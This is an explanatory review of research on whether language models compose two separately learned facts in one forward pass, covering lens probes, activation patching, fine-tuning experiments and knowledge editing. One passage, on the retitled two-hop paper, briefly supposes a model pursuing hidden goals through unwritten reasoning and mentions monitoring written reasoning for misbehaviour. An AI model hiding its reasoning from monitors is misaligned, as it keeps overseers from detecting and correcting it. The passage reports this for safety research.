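How the network represents the inputs and outputs was a better predictor of whether the intermediate term was readable. A network starts by converting each token into a list of numbers, and $W_U$ contains a similar list for every token it can output. For some tasks, adding one fixed list to any input's list gives a result close to the correct output's list. The more closely a task fitted this pattern, the less likely the intermediate term was to be readable ($r^2 = 0.65$). Perhaps pretraining has turned the whole composition into something like a single relation. However, the lists for different years are probably alike, so adding a fixed list could give a result close to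 the right year without encoding anything about the particular film.

The logit lens detects only information that a state holds in much the same form as an output token, so the director might be present even when the lens doesn't detect that bridge entity. Biran and colleagues recovered bridge entities from early layers where the lens didn't rank them among the top tokens. Repeating the analysis with a version of Patchscopes gave similar results, although the link with the fixed shift was weaker ($r^2 = 0.30$).

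A readable bridge entity can also be misleading, because a model may represent it and still answer wrongly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found this in several tasks. It also tested the effect of patching a state from a run producing the German opposite of one word into a run producing the Spanish opposite of another. If the state carried the first word's opposite, the patch should shift the model towards the Spanish translation of that opposite. It did, but it weakened the original answer far more than it strengthened the new one.

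Both routes can also operate in the same forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers, with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. The graph contained a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

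An attribution graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by changing the features inside Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut can't have determined the answer alone.

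The researchers chose this example because their method worked on it. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result shows that Claude can use a two-step route but not how often it does. They also found that Claude used several routes on almost every prompt. This makes it hard to classify a particular answer as composed or memorised, because both processes may have contributed.

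### Testing whether the network uses the bridge

A later experiment extended the swapping test from a single example to 50 two-hop prompts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. The logit lens assumes that a concept looks the same in every layer, which makes it unreliable in earlier ones. Their Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer:

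$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix estimates how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the states in the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider component of the hidden states with an ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer on 54% of prompts in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases, the model may have used a direct route or represented the bridge in a form that the lens can't isolate. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts with single-token names.

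Swapping the bridge took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the bridge before it has the answer. If the bridge swap had worked only because the spider component already included some of the answer "8" and the ant component some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same study includes a clear case of a lens reading a concept that the model doesn't use for its task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with different tasks, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Any lens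 would give much the same reading in both tasks, so only the swap shows that the model used the concept to name the author but not to continue the passage.

They also removed the ten most active lens concepts at each word, over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Composition therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of intermediate concept that these lenses can detect.

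### Reading the computation across filler tokens

Filler tokens give researchers more hidden states to examine. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which answered more accurately when a row of dots or a count followed the question. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon.

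The model attends directly to the question when it answers without filler, but when filler dots are added, the dots attend to the question and the answer position attends largely to the dots. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, adding filler reduced the answer position's attention to the question from 16% to 3–4%, while the filler received 13–18%. The logit lens showed the first atomic number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the final layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

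To test whether the model used these numbers, Brauer and colleagues copied what attention reads at the filler positions from one run into another. For sums with one recalled fact, this moved the first run's answer from about 96th to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible outputs, and made it the second run's output 13% of the time. For sums with two facts, most of the effect came from the few positions where the relevant number was readable, and copying only 12 positions produced 93% of the effect of copying them all.

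These sums need two look-ups in parallel, so they don't test nested questions. Another task used nested questions, such as what the last letter is in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the bridge entity (a city or a chemical element) was among the top two words decoded from the filler in 67% of cases. Brauer and colleagues ran their copying tests on sums and systems of equations, so for nested questions about facts they showed only that the bridge entity could be decoded.

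Each equation problem involved a chain of calculations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a pass without it, but they were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that filler gives an ordinary forward pass more positions to compute in, rather than acting as a chain of thought with the words left out.

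Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing the question. They collected the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest across the filler, and asked another language model what the first one had been working on. The better of two such judges identified the values in 82% to 94% of correct examples, depending on the model and the task. It inferred some of them from context. When the researchers replaced the two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3's list with random ones, the judge still named the right pair 39% of the time, presumably from clues such as the names of elements. The method also requires access to the hidden states, so outsiders can't use it to check how Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra composes facts.

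## Experiments that teach the two facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people, so the models couldn't have already memorised the answers, as they might in tests on real-world facts. The researchers made up 693 chains of three names: a person, that person's spouse, and the city where the spouse was born. The two facts in each chain appeared in separate documents. For instance, a model learns from one document that Russ's spouse is Hay and from another that Hay was born in Showing, and it can work out where Russ's spouse was born only by combining the two.

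The names are ordinary English words because the researchers wanted each one to be a single token for Llama 3. Each document was a short exchange in which a user asked about characters from a fictional saga called "Spouses" and the assistant answered. The researchers divided the chains into two groups:

| | Single-hop questions | Two-hop, with chain of thought | Two-hop, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
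| 450 chains | training | training | training |
| 243 chains | training | test | test |

The 450 chains gave the models hundreds of examples of composition, to encourage them to learn a general method. A model could instead memorise these answers, so the researchers tested it on the other 243 chains, for which it had seen only the individual facts. They wrote every question and answer in 30 phrasings, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model learn a fact and not just a sentence. This made $(450 \times 4 + 243 \times 2) \times 30 = 68{,}580$ training examples.

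Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to give only the answer, all four scored at chance. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini with written steps, and the researchers think this may have to do with OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

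Accuracy can miss partial knowledge, because a model might assign the right city a fairly high probability and still name another. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. They compared it with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. If the model had even partial knowledge of where Russ's spouse was born, it would assign "Showing" a higher probability than a city from somebody else's chain, and the loss would be lower on the right answers than on the shuffled ones. For Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

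Llama 3's direct answers to two-hop questions were at chance whichever examples of composition its training included. When the researchers removed either the examples with written steps or all the two-hop examples, the model still learned the single facts but became much worse at composing them in writing.

### Two remedies that failed

The researchers first suspected that the order of the layers was the problem, because fine-tuning might have stored many of the second facts in earlier layers than the first facts.

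However, storing the facts in the wrong order can't explain a score at chance. If each fact were stored in one random layer, the first fact would come before the second about half of the time (48% in a network with 32 layers, since both would sometimes be in the same layer). A model with no other problem should therefore answer about 50% of the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because a network may store a fact more than once. If it stored each fact in two random places, the look-up would fail only if both copies of the second fact came before both copies of the first. That is one of six equally likely orders, so accuracy should be about 83%.

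This argument assumes that fine-tuning spreads facts evenly over the layers. If it put nearly all new facts in the same few layers, or consistently stored the first fact in too late a layer, the order could be wrong far more often. The researchers tested the idea by controlling where Llama 3 stored the facts. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all the layers on the two-hop questions. They ran these stages twice to reduce forgetting. For comparison, they trained another model in the same stages without restricting the layers.

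Neither model could answer the new two-hop questions directly. With the restricted layers, the loss fell slightly but stayed close to that of random answers. The test has some weaknesses. Training in stages made the model worse at single-hop questions and at written composition, so it had fewer facts to combine. The final stage also changed every layer, which could have disturbed the arrangement. But the model still knew some of the facts, and if order had been the only obstacle, it should have combined at least a few of them.

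The second remedy was to reward the network for finding the bridge entity. Ordinary training rewards the right final answer, however the network gets there, so a network can do well by memorising that "Russ's spouse" goes with "Showing". Balesni and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, and $c$ is the weight of the new term. They calculated $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ from the hidden state after layer 10, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity. In one version, they read the state with the logit lens and penalised the network unless it gave "Hay" a high probability. In the other, they penalised it unless the state resembled the network's input embedding for "Hay".

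The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance level on the test questions. For the logit-lens version, chance level is about 10, equivalent to giving the right name a probability of 1 in 22,000. The network had apparently memorised which bridge entity went with each training question without learning to look one up. Its direct answers did not improve.

The network never had the right bridge entity at layer 10 on the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether having it there would have been enough. The researchers also point out that their penalty didn't reward the network for using the bridge entity in a second look-up. A loss that did so would be hard to compute for a large model.

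### When the facts share a document

The models succeeded when the two facts appeared together. In one version of the experiment, the researchers put both facts in the prompt at test time, which is much easier because the network doesn't have to recall either fact.

In the other version, the two facts were in consecutive sentences of the same training document, and the prompt contained neither. Models could then answer two-hop questions directly, probably because of the word order in these documents. The network has already read "Russ" when it predicts "Showing", so training can link the two names without involving Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggested this in the first version of the paper. If they are right, the model has learned a single new fact about Russ.

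Documents in pretraining data rarely put two related facts side by side, so the researchers also tested what happens when other text separates the facts within one document. For Llama 3, a few extra details about the same couple, such as their heights and their interest in climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was still lower than for random answers, which was not the case when the two facts were in separate documents.

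It is unclear how much of this success involves composition. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the model might only be associating each person with the cities in the same document. Balesni and colleagues agreed that success in this setting probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished they had compared the model's performance with picking a name at random from the document.

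The same reader repeated the test with three extra couples and got about 25% right, compared with about 5% in the paper. The reader took this as evidence of real two-hop reasoning, but a document about four couples names four cities, so a model that remembered the document and picked one of its cities at random would also be right 25% of the time. The reader then proposed a better test, counting how often the model names a wrong city from the right document. If it names the correct city much more often than the others, association alone can't explain the result. The difference between 5% and 25% also shows how much these results depend on random choices in training. The authors said the variance was high and that they had averaged over three runs.

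Llama 3 could answer where Russ's spouse was born when both facts were in the same training document, but not when they were in separate ones. The experiment confirms that co-occurrence can be enough for a model to answer real-world questions correctly.

### One invented fact and one real one

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues used semi-synthetic questions, which join an invented fact to a real one. For example, they taught a model that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model had already learned who created Python.

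They built 17 datasets of this kind with various types of bridge entity. On average, models answered more than 99% of the first hops correctly, about 65% of the second hops, and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If a model succeeded whenever it could do both hops, and the two were independent, its accuracy would be

$$0.99 \times 0.65 \approx 0.64,$$

or 64%. The actual score was less than a third of that. Out of every 100 questions, the model could do both look-ups for about 64 but answered only 20. If all 20 successes were among those 64, the compositionality gap was 44/64, or 69%.

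Accuracy also varied considerably with the types of bridge entity and answer, with some results much better than the average and others much worse. In the online discussion, the authors called latent two-hop reasoning unreliable and said they hadn't meant to suggest that it "just works".

Even 20% may overstate how often the models composed the facts, because some answers are easy to guess. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran this experiment and also measured how well the models did before they had learned the invented facts. Shi's version has 18 sets of 20 facts and 1,380 two-hop questions. One asks for the city of the bridge where the invented Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works. These are the results:

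| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions before fine-tuning | 8% | 9% |
| Two-hop questions after fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| The same, with the logit-lens penalty | 22% | 20% |
| Second hop alone, with the real entity named | 67% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, the models had no information about where Zara worked, so their scores of 8% and 9% must have come from guessing. For example, a model that always associates bridges with San Francisco will sometimes be right. If Llama 3 kept those correct guesses after fine-tuning, composition accounts for only about nine of its 17 percentage points. Those nine points are still around 120 questions, too many to be chance. Qwen 2.5 gained only two points, which could be chance.

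Balesni and colleagues partly guarded against guessing by also comparing the loss on the right answers with the loss on shuffled ones. A general preference for San Francisco would lower both losses equally, so the comparison is better evidence of composition than accuracy is, though it doesn't measure how often a model would answer correctly.

The logit-lens penalty did somewhat better here than with two invented facts. It nearly doubled Qwen 2.5's score, but both models still scored far lower than on the second hop alone. Shi got Llama 3 to 49% with a different penalty, which pushes the hidden state produced by the bridge entity's description toward the one produced by its name. The low scores therefore seem to come from the way ordinary fine-tuning stores a new fact rather than from an inability to compose facts in one forward pass.

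### From a curse to a set of lessons

The paper's title and main claim changed as these results came in. Balesni and colleagues first published it in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. In the subtitle, they claimed that a language model taught A→B and B→C does not pick up A→C. They used "two-hop curse" to mean a complete failure to compose facts learned separately. The name recalls the reversal curse, which all three authors had helped to describe a year earlier, and they later said they had expected to find something similar.

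At that point, their evidence consisted of the experiments with two invented facts and a test of commercial and open models on real-world questions. When the models had to answer the real-world questions directly, they scored zero on more than half of the question types. The researchers suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited. Such a limit would be good for safety, because a model that can't reason internally would have to write its plans down, where people could read them, and it would be harder for the model to pursue hidden goals.

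The 2025 version of the paper, renamed *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, included the semi-synthetic questions and concluded that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. The earlier results still stood, but they no longer supported the general claim in the old subtitle, because the model also learned Kevin's favourite language and the creator of Python separately and can sometimes combine them.

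The authors also withdrew the inference about safety. In the discussion, they explained that they had studied simple questions and models that were not the most advanced, and that they had no clean explanation for the results. They recommend testing directly whether written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, by giving models realistic tasks while another model monitors what they write.

Researchers still use the old name, "two-hop curse", but not always in the same sense. Shi uses it for a model's failure to use a newly taught fact as a step towards something it already knows. This includes the semi-synthetic questions, on which Balesni and colleagues had found the partial success that changed their conclusion. A report that a model has the two-hop curse may therefore mean that the model never composes two new facts, or only that it composes a new fact with an old one less often than it should.

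### Is fine-tuning the problem?

One objection to these experiments is that models don't normally learn facts this way. The pretraining data covers Python in a vast number of documents of different kinds, mixed with text about everything else, while the fine-tuning data covers Hay in a few dozen phrasings of the same few questions. Facts learned from the fine-tuning data might be harder to combine, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

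Balesni and colleagues answered this objection in the 2024 version. They said the 30 phrasings taught the models the facts themselves, not just particular sentences, because the models could use the facts when they reasoned in writing. They also argued that fine-tuning and pretraining store knowledge in similar ways. For example, other researchers had found the reversal curse both in fine-tuned models and in models that learned their facts in pretraining, whether from real or invented text.

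The first reply shows that the models could recall the facts, which nobody doubts, but not that they stored them in a form that a forward pass can use for a second look-up. Written reasoning doesn't require facts to be stored that way. The second reply is better evidence, but fine-tuning and pretraining can share one weakness and still differ in another. The semi-synthetic experiment suggests they do, because models that never composed two fine-tuned facts sometimes succeeded when the second fact came from pretraining.

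That comparison is imperfect because the experiments differ in other ways. The semi-synthetic questions have real bridge entities and cover many more relations. In the experiment with two invented facts, the people and cities have names like View and Walking, which are also ordinary words, and this may have made them harder for the model to treat as people. The researchers also tested only one arrangement, with the invented fact first and the real one second. They did not test the reverse, such as by teaching a model an invented fact about Python and then asking about the language that Guido van Rossum created. They said in the discussion that Jiahai Feng, whose earlier work they built on, had run an experiment of this kind.

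Models can fail in the same way on facts they learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Karmim and colleagues found this with invented people who never appeared in a compositional context in the pretraining text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same failure in models trained from scratch whenever the second fact had never served as a second hop in training. Both studies used small models and artificial data, so they don't show how a large model handles facts from ordinary text.

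The important difference may be how many facts the bridge entity appears in. Hay appears in only two, one as the answer and one as the subject, and each bridge entity in the 450 training chains was used in only one two-hop question. Python appears in a huge number of facts, and probably in many sentences that combine two of them. One reader suggested that a model might not form a single, reusable representation of something it has seen in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues thought this plausible but said they had no good explanation for why real facts work better.

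Their reply also leaves open whether newer models would do better. The four models they fine-tuned came out in 2024, and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports large gains since then. But those gains were on facts from pretraining, so they don't show whether a newer model could combine two invented facts.

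## Why a newly taught fact can be stated but not used

After fine-tuning, a model could state that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but it couldn't combine the two facts in a single forward pass. One possible reason is that Hay is the output of the first fact and the input to the second. Learning to produce "Hay" after reading "Russ" shapes a hidden state that makes "Hay" the likely next token. Learning to produce "Showing" after reading "Hay" ties that look-up to the state the network forms when the name is in the text. The training doesn't require these two states to be alike.

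Balesni and colleagues offered a speculative explanation for their results. A two-hop question needs the bridge entity both as the output of one look-up and as the input to the next, but a state suited to producing an entity's name may be no use for looking up facts about that entity. This fits the cases where their models succeeded. When a model writes out the steps, the bridge entity becomes a token it can read, and a model that saw both facts in one document may not need the bridge entity at all.

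Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch support the idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested whether a network could start a second look-up from the hidden state produced by the first, and found that it never could on two-hop questions unlike those in training. Composition became possible after the researchers added training examples called identity bridges, which contain no facts and only require the network to repeat the name of a bridge entity. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. Without identity bridges, the network learns both hops but represents the bridge entity in two nearly unrelated ways, and composition fails.

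A large language model can already repeat a name it has read, so this exact gap is unlikely for names it knows well. If a mismatch causes the model's failures, it probably comes from how fine-tuning stores a new fact.

### Where fine-tuning puts a fact

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied how fine-tuning a model on a fact affects its answer to a different question. For example, they taught a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and tested whether it could infer that people in his city speak Japanese.

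Feng and colleagues divide the attention heads and feed-forward layers involved into three groups. Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo as changes in their weights. Upstream components turn the question into a state that activates this link, and downstream components use the result, Tokyo, to look up Japanese. The upstream and downstream components, together called extractive structures, can work with the weights they had before fine-tuning.

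To find the informative components, the researchers considered what would happen if a single component $C$ received its fine-tuned weights while the rest of the model kept its old ones:

$$\mathcal{I}_C = \mathcal{R}[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures how well the model predicts the right answer, for instance by its log-probability. The component's original weights are $W_C$, and its fine-tuned weights are $W'_C$. A high score means the changes in this one component help the model answer correctly. The researchers used an approximation to calculate the score for many components at once.

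In the open model OLMo 7B, the important components depended on the new fact's position in the chain. They were mostly feed-forward layers among the first 24 when the new fact was the first hop, and mostly in the last eight layers when it was the second. For example, the new fact is the second hop when the model is taught that London has a new mayor and then asked who is mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. Balesni and colleagues did not run an experiment like this, with a new second fact.

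Feng and colleagues checked the finding by freezing some layers, so that fine-tuning could change only the others. They ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the position of the right one, counting from zero. These are the average ranks for the two-hop questions:

| Frozen layers | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
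| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly. Asking about John Doe's city would therefore not show whether a model can use the fact as a first hop or largely can't.

These results look much better than the 20% accuracy in the semi-synthetic experiments of Balesni and colleagues, but the measure is more lenient because a model can rank "Japanese" above every other language on the list and still begin its answer with something else. Balesni and colleagues also note that the tests used only one type of entity, with people linked to cities.

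### How a model learns to use stored facts

Fine-tuning has to store a fact in a form that components from pretraining can use. Feng and colleagues think these components develop when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned where John Doe lives and is then trained on a sentence that gives the language spoken in his city. It can memorise the sentence, or it can learn to derive the language from the stored fact. If the sentence about the language comes first, the model has no stored fact to derive it from.

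If this is right, the order of the training data should matter. Feng and colleagues tested this with an invented rule that assigned a random animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on both kinds of statement about one group of people, then taught them only the "dax" facts about new people. Models that had seen the "dax" facts first, or mixed with the "wug" implications, were much better at inferring the new people's animals than models that had seen the implications first. All the models had learned the original statements. The implications-first models still improved a little, which the researchers attribute to another mechanism that they did not identify.

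The theory also predicts that the ability to draw these inferences can be moved from one model to another. If a model learns facts $F$ and then their implications, the weight changes from the second stage should contain a method for turning cities into animals. The researchers added these changes to a model that had learned a different set of facts $F'$, with the same people assigned to other cities:

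$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\,\text{Impl}\,F} - W_F)$$

The average rank of the animals implied by the new assignments improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the added weight changes came from a model trained only on the implications, the rank was 8.38. The transferred weights therefore contained more than a list of people and animals, although they also included some memorised pairs.

### Editing a fact and testing its consequences

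Other evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Early tests checked whether the model could state the new fact in various phrasings and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. In 2023, two benchmarks also began to test facts that follow from the new one.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *MQuAKE*: if a model is edited so that the British prime minister is Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and asked it questions with two to four hops. After editing with a method called MEMIT, the model recalled 96% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original questions correctly.

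When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy after editing reached 11.8% with MEMIT and 19.9% with the best method. Writing down the bridge entity should remove any mismatch between output and input, so such a mismatch can't fully explain the low accuracy. The editing methods may have taught the model facts that it could state only in certain contexts.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a wider test called RippleEdits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model must name the professions of Prince's siblings in one question, which makes the new sibling a bridge entity. In another, it must name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince), so the new sibling is the answer.

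The test includes only edits that the model can state, along with questions that rely on facts it already knows. Methods that changed the weights averaged between 38% and 66% over all six kinds of question. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, and for LLaMA 7B it beat one leading editing method by 29 percentage points. The hypothesis would predict this, because the prompt contains the new entity's name. But with the fact in the prompt, the model also doesn't need to recall the edit.

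### Why the second look-up misses the new fact

Shi separated MQuAKE questions by whether the newly taught entity is the answer or a bridge to another fact. Suppose a model has learned that Ana, a novelist, is Italian, and fine-tuning changes her citizenship to Norwegian. If a question asks for the nationality of the author of one of her novels, the answer is "Norwegian", which the model has just been trained to state. Fine-tuned models answered such questions correctly 81% to 89% of the time. If the question asks for the head of state of the country where Ana is a citizen, the model has to use Norway as a bridge to something it learned in pretraining.

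Shi tested 213 questions of the second kind on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The models recalled the edited facts 97% to 100% of the time and the second facts 86% to 91% of the time, but after ordinary fine-tuning they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. An average over the whole benchmark can hide this failure, because in the main Qwen 2.5 test 241 of the 300 two-hop questions had the newly written entity as their answer.

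Depending on the model and the training method, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers named the bridge entity itself. For instance, after an edit moved the origin of a band called the Fireballs to England, a model named "England" as the head of state of the band's country. Other wrong answers were based on the old fact. After an edit moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, the model still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

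To find out where the second look-up gets its input, Shi took the unedited model's hidden state for an entity from a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Norway", and patched it into a prompt at the end of a description of that entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Ana". In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, this worked best in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. Across the three models, patching raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the prompt named the entity.

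Shi also blocked later words from attending to the description, starting at different layers. In Qwen 2.5, blocking from layer 24 onwards made almost no difference, so the network had finished using the description by then. Shi uses the term "reading window" for the layers in which the second look-up uses the bridge entity. However, even blocking from early layers onwards removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. The remaining correct answers must have reached the end of the prompt by another route, possibly a memorised link between the question and its answer.

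The most direct test used the 213 questions, written as unfinished sentences. At the description of the bridge entity, Shi replaced the fine-tuned model's state with the unedited model's state for the new entity. For the existing training methods on Qwen 2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. Using the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The replacement didn't change any weights, so the second look-up must have survived fine-tuning, which had failed to provide the input that the look-up needed.

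### Training the description to match the name

Shi turned this result into a training method called LEGIBLE, which adds the following penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

In the example, $s$ is Ana and $o$ is Norway. The description $d(s)$ is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Ana", and $h_t(d(s))$ is the hidden state at its last token after layer $t$ in the model being trained. The target $e_t(o)$ is the unedited model's state at the same layer for "Norway" in the neutral sentence. The numerator is the squared distance between the two states, so the penalty is zero when they match. The denominator scales this distance relative to the size of the target. Shi sets $t$ at the end of the reading window, which is layer 24 in Qwen 2.5.

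A second penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, discourages changes to the equivalent states for three other people, so that making Ana Norwegian doesn't make everyone Norwegian. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the text and $w$ is 3. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

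After ordinary fine-tuning, the model writes "Norway" when asked for Ana's country, but the description of that country can still produce a state closer to Italy in the middle layers, so the second look-up may return the Italian president. With the new penalty, the description produces a state like the one for "Norway", and the look-up can return the Norwegian king. On the test questions for Qwen 2.5, the median relative distance from the new entity at layer 24 was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.16 after Shi's method.

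Accuracy on the 213 questions improved accordingly:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning examples | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |

The last row measures how well each model composes its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 scored 71% with the edited facts and 54% with these original facts. The comparison isn't exact, because the original question might need Italy's head of state and the edited one Norway's, and the model may know one better than the other. The scoring was also generous, since it accepted the right answer anywhere in the output and gave the model two ways of answering each question. Under a stricter score, the model still did better with the edited facts, at 50% compared with 35%.

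The method still worked when questions described the bridge entity in words that were not among the training descriptions. About three quarters of the questions did this, and Qwen 2.5 got 69% of them right. The edits damaged other knowledge, though less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Qwen 2.5 kept 66% of the facts it had known that had the same relation but a different subject with Shi's method, and 42% with ordinary fine-tuning.

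### What form the bridge entity needs

Shi's comparisons also make the original hypothesis more precise by suggesting that the useful "input" is the state that forms after several layers have processed the name. Training the description to match the vector that the network uses to output a name gave only 22% to 23% on the 213 questions, and matching the vector that represents the name before the first layer gave 25% to 27%. This may explain why the two auxiliary penalties Balesni and colleagues tried, which aimed at similar targets, were ineffective.

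However, a state that is ready to output a name can also work as an input, as long as it carries the information that the second look-up uses. Shi also tried a target taken from a prompt where the model was about to repeat the entity's name, which it did at least 99% of the time. This gave 67% on Qwen 2.5, almost as good as the neutral sentence.

Where the edit is made also matters. AlphaEdit, a method that writes facts into early feed-forward layers, scored 53% on the Qwen 2.5 questions without a penalty on the bridge entity. But when the edited fact was the second hop, the three edited models answered only 2% to 12% of questions correctly. Shi attributes this to the edit depending on its subject being named in the prompt. The result also agrees with the finding of Feng and colleagues that facts stored in early layers work as first hops but not as second hops.

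Models can also fail to use facts they learned in pretraining. Shi took true facts that Qwen 2.5 already knew and rewrote them with the same method, adding no new information. The test questions combined these facts with a relation absent from this training, and Shi counted only questions for which the model knew both facts. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The improvement did not extend to facts that Shi hadn't rewritten.

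*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) draws a similar distinction between active facts, which support further inferences, and inert facts, which a model can recall but not use in a given task. It found that recall predicted these inferences less well than whether a simple linear function could read the fact from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. The inferences were statistical generalisations rather than two-hop questions, so they may depend on different mechanisms.

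### When both facts are new

Shi's results on the 213 questions don't explain why models fail when both facts are new. Only the first fact in each question was edited, and the model could have learned the second in pretraining. The model already has a useful state for Norway and a way to get from that state to the Norwegian king. In the experiments with Russ and Hay, it has neither. Before fine-tuning, a model's state for "Hay" would represent dried grass, so copying it wouldn't help the model find where a person was born. With Shi's method, the model did answer 85% to 89% of the MQuAKE questions in which both facts had been edited, but the bridge entities were real and the model had just practised stating the answers.

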